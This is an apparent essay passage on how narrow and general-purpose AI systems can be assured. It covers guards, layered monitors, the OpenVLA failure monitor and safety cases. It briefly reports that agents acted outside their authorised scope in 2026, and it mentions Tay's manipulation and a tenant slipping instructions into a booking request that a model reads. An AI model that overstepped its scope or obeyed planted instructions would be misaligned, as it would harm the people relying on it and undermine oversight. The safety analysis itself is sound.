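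| Sepsis alert | A patient's record | Known late, and dependent on the definition | Alert or no alert | Late or needless treatment, overloaded nurses | Ordinary screening |
| Driverless taxi | Whatever happens in the street | Clear in most traffic, unclear in emergencies | Steering, braking, accelerating | Collision, obstruction, danger to passengers | Stopping, which blocked streets when many cars did it |
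| General-purpose agent | Any text, and often images | Different for every request | Whatever its accounts and tools allow | As varied as its uses | Usually a person who takes over |

Only the ACAS Xu prototype has inputs that are easy to describe completely, and none of the five systems has a correct output that is easy to define in every case. The agent differs from the rest most clearly in the column of actions. A limit on actions, such as the fixed range of water temperatures at the chiller plants, holds even when the model's predictions are wrong. The office controller cannot send an email, whatever its inputs, because it is connected only to the dampers, fans and coils.

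An agent that can use a computer has no such physical limit, so its developers have to rely on instructions, permissions and software barriers. In 2026, general-purpose agents acted outside their authorised scope several times.

When a system can take only a few actions, designers can ask of each one what would happen if the system took it at the wrong time or failed to take it. Such a system can still do harm, since steering or braking at the wrong moment can kill someone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when a system has a specific function, designers can predict its hazards from that function and the environment in which people use it. Designers of a general-purpose system would have to consider every function and every environment.

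Limiting a system to a specific function can also remove hazards. If a company builds a medical adviser on top of a language model, the adviser never needs to ask the model how to make a chemical weapon, so the company can block such questions altogether.

Tracing harms becomes easier still when there are few possible responses. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument for simple emergency systems in cars. Many different circumstances lead to crashes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the emergency system does not need to know how the danger arose. The carbon dioxide alarm in the office works for the same reason. (They also give the reply that forward collisions are only one of many hazards and that sudden braking is a poor remedy for some of the others.)

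A fallback is also easier to build for a single task. The office's simple rules can take over from the learned controller because they do the same job, though less well. An agent's work changes with each request, so no simple program can replace it, even at lower quality. The usual fallback is to stop the agent and give the task to a person, who may find half-finished work and messages that can't be unsent.

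### Objections from open streets, missing inputs and broad training

Driving shows that a single task can have an open environment. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, is a simpler example. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Microsoft designed it to learn from casual and playful conversation, but hostile users got it to make racist remarks in less than a day, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Tay had one purpose, but it met almost none of the five conditions because anybody could talk to it and it could write anything. The number of tasks a system performs is therefore only a rough guide, and a producer should check the five conditions directly.

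Each input that designers leave out makes the system easier to check but less able to detect a change, such as the heat lamps in Syracuse, which anyone who walked into the room would have seen at once.

One objection is that broad training may be safer than narrow training. Fewer conditions will be new to a model trained on pictures and text about almost everything. Such a model might also monitor a narrow system, for example by checking a camera image of the office and reporting the lamps. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for cars. If the perception system reports a bicycle on a motorway, a second layer with common-sense knowledge could reject the report, because bicycles are not allowed there and this one may be a picture on the back of a truck. They find it plausible that the two layers would fail independently, but say that neither theory nor experiments have confirmed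 this.

Recent evidence on broadly trained models is mixed. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its developers built it from models already trained on large collections of images and text. In a simulator, a version tuned for the test tasks succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts. When the researchers covered part of the image with a black rectangle, it succeeded in 17. Broad training did not protect the model from this simple disturbance, but the experiment did not include a narrowly trained model, which might have done even worse.

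Mahato and Ren also trained a simple monitor on the model's internal values to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. On failed attempts with the black rectangle, the monitor's AUROC was 0.972, where guessing would score 0.5. Another method, which measured how much the robot's chosen movements varied when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.689.

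In practice the monitor would have warned too often. With the alarm threshold set at the top 5 percent of scores on undisturbed attempts, it gave 3.32 warnings per attempt on those same attempts. Some may have been justified, since 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts failed in the main test. The high score also comes from attempts with the same tasks and starting positions as those used for training, so Mahato and Ren do not claim that the monitor can predict failures in new situations. It is also hard to explain why none of 100 attempts failed with altered colours, when the model did worse on unaltered images.

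The experiment shows that a broadly trained model can contain information about its own upcoming failure, but it does not test whether such a model can detect anomalies in another system. Mahato and Ren cite other researchers who have come closer to testing this by using a separate model to recognise and explain a robot's failures.

The office team could still try the idea at little risk by allowing the general model only one action, handing control to the simple rules. The model could then take in any picture, but at worst it would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. A false alarm wastes some energy in the office but could make an aircraft abandon its landing approach, so the same monitor would need much better evidence there.

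### Assuring the system around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and want engineers to concentrate on the second, spending less effort on making a model trustworthy and more on the equipment, checks and people around it.

If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without a failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, so showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers avoid this because they understand how their systems work and have strong grounds to believe that the design contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that with this prior confidence, n hours of successful tests can justify about 10n hours of use. Justifying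 100,000 hours of use may be enough for the first year of service, and that takes 10,000 hours of testing. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to claim the same prior confidence.

One recommended protection is a guard, a separate check that can override the model. The strongest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the aircraft, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back at the boundary. Neither needs machine learning, so engineers can assure the guard by traditional means, whatever the model does.

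Self-driving cars are harder to guard, because the guard must locate pedestrians, and doing that reliably usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, a second learned system could prevent most dangerous situations, so a simple emergency brake would rarely have to act. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million, but only if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no feasible test can establish this, and some situations may be difficult for every layer.

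A guard needs a definition of unacceptable behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct output is hard to specify or check for in general-purpose agents. An agent can also cause harm by doing what a malicious user asks. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want to replace it with systems engineering. That conclusion seems too strong for agents. Where a guard cannot distinguish good output from bad, safety depends more on the model's own tendencies, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued.

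Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a framework that covers both kinds of system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the framework, from the University of York, combines four arguments:

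- an ethical argument, which weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness
- an argument about the whole system, including its hazards, monitoring, backups and human oversight
- an argument about any model trained for one purpose, which follows AMLAS, the York guidance described earlier
- an argument about any general-purpose model, with evidence from capability tests, outside audits and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave

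Whether a model performs one task or many, its producer still has to make an argument about the whole system, which includes listing hazards and testing fallbacks. The evidence about the model differs, however. The producer of a runway detector can compare the training images with the approaches the aircraft will fly. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know its eventual applications and can only test capabilities that seem important, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

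A safety case, by definition, covers a specific application and environment, and a general-purpose model has neither until somebody builds it into a product. If a company used a language model to choose among the office's permitted damper settings, the company could analyse most of the hazards much as the office team did. It would also have to deal with some new ones, such as a tenant who slips instructions into a booking request that the model reads.

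Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer and that writing them can become mere paperwork. A review made this criticism after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.
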